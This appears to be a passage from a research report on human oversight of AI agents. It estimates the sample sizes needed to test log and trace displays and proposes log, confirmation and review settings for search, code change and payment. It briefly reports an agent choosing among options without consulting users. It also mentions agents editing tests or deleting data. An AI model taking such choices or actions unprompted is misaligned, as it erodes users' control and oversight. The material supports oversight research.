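Existing tests of trace displays are small. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about agent runs in two interfaces. The researchers balanced the order and had exactly two people view each run in each interface. This design can reveal a large difference in how well people look things up, but overseers rarely get a list of questions that directs them to the relevant part of a log.

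The number of judgements needed depends mostly on the size of the difference. For two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a standard approximation for each condition is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of finding a real one. The controlled study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 48 judgements per condition and found accuracy rates of 72.9% and 77.1%. If those were the true rates, a study would need roughly 1,700 independent judgements per condition to detect the difference.

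Larger differences take far fewer judgements to detect. With the illustrative figures, distinguishing plain grouping (27%) from the display that exposes risky steps (48%) would take about 80 judgements of bad runs per condition. Distinguishing the full list (23%) from plain grouping would take about 2,000, so it makes sense to test the display that exposes risky steps first.

The judgements also have to be independent, and they rarely are, because some reviewers are more careful than others and each person's answers tend to resemble each other. With $m$ judgements per person and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, a study that gives each person only one display needs about $1 + (m - 1)\rho$ times as many judgements. Ten judgements each and a correlation of 0.1 would raise the number needed from 1,700 to about 3,200 per display, or 320 people. Letting every reviewer use both displays on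 different runs helps, because each person's general carefulness then affects both results. Answers about the same run can still resemble each other, so the analysis has to allow for that too.

Realistic conditions require an even larger test. Reviewers probably pay more attention when half of the runs contain errors than when one in twenty does. But at one in twenty, collecting 1,700 judgements of bad runs would take 34,000 judgements in total for each display. A compromise is to use many bad runs for the main comparison, then check in a smaller group whether detection falls when errors are rare.

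Most teams lack the resources for any of this, and they may not need it. If a company inserts 20 of its own past mistakes into ordinary reviews and its staff find five, their true detection rate is very probably below half. That is enough to show that the company shouldn't rely on its current display, though it doesn't show which display is best.

### Settings for three cases

No experiment has tested the following settings. They are judgements based on the ranking and the cost calculation.

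| Setting | Low-stakes search | Code change | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Searches, pages opened and sources used | Every command with its arguments and result, and a system-level record of scripts | Payee, amount, account, terms and approval |
| Default display | Answer, sources and assumptions | Steps grouped by what they affect, with risky steps on their own lines | One line per payment, with totals by payee |
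| Before the step | No confirmation | Confirmation if the user couldn't restore what changes | Confirmation of the exact payment |
| Afterwards | A closer look only if something seems wrong | Review of the changes and of the evidence for claims | Comparison with the bank's record |

In a low-stakes search, the agent only reads, and a wrong answer may waste a few minutes. A search is not low-stakes if the user is about to spend a lot of money based on the answer. For a low-stakes search, the log can keep the steps collapsed but should show the assumptions, because they take little time to check. Three participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that aquarium prices varied by day, and each wanted a different calculation: the average price, the highest price, or weekend prices only. The line "Used the average daily price" would let each of them correct the answer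 if needed, without reading the rest of the log.

A code change needs more detail, but only for some actions. Version control can undo most edits, so a single line such as "Edited 12 files in `billing`" is usually enough if the reader can open the changes. Deletions outside version control, changes to live systems, messages to other people and edits to the tests should each get their own line. In the clean-up run, the agent could delete `build` and `.cache` without asking, but it should stop before deleting `runs` unless the software finds another copy. The display should also show which version of the code the last test run covered.

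The details of a payment are most useful just before the money leaves. Participants in Tang and colleagues' experiment were willing to delegate tedious typing and searching, but not financial transactions, because they feared overspending. OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before placing an order, but participants were frustrated when it had chosen between several valid options without consulting them. A prompt that gives only the total would hide such a choice. "Pay $240 for a refundable ticket; the non-refundable one costs $180" takes a few seconds longer to read and lets the user decide. Because people also approve bad requests, a spending limit that covers all payments to the same payee should apply even after the user has clicked "yes".
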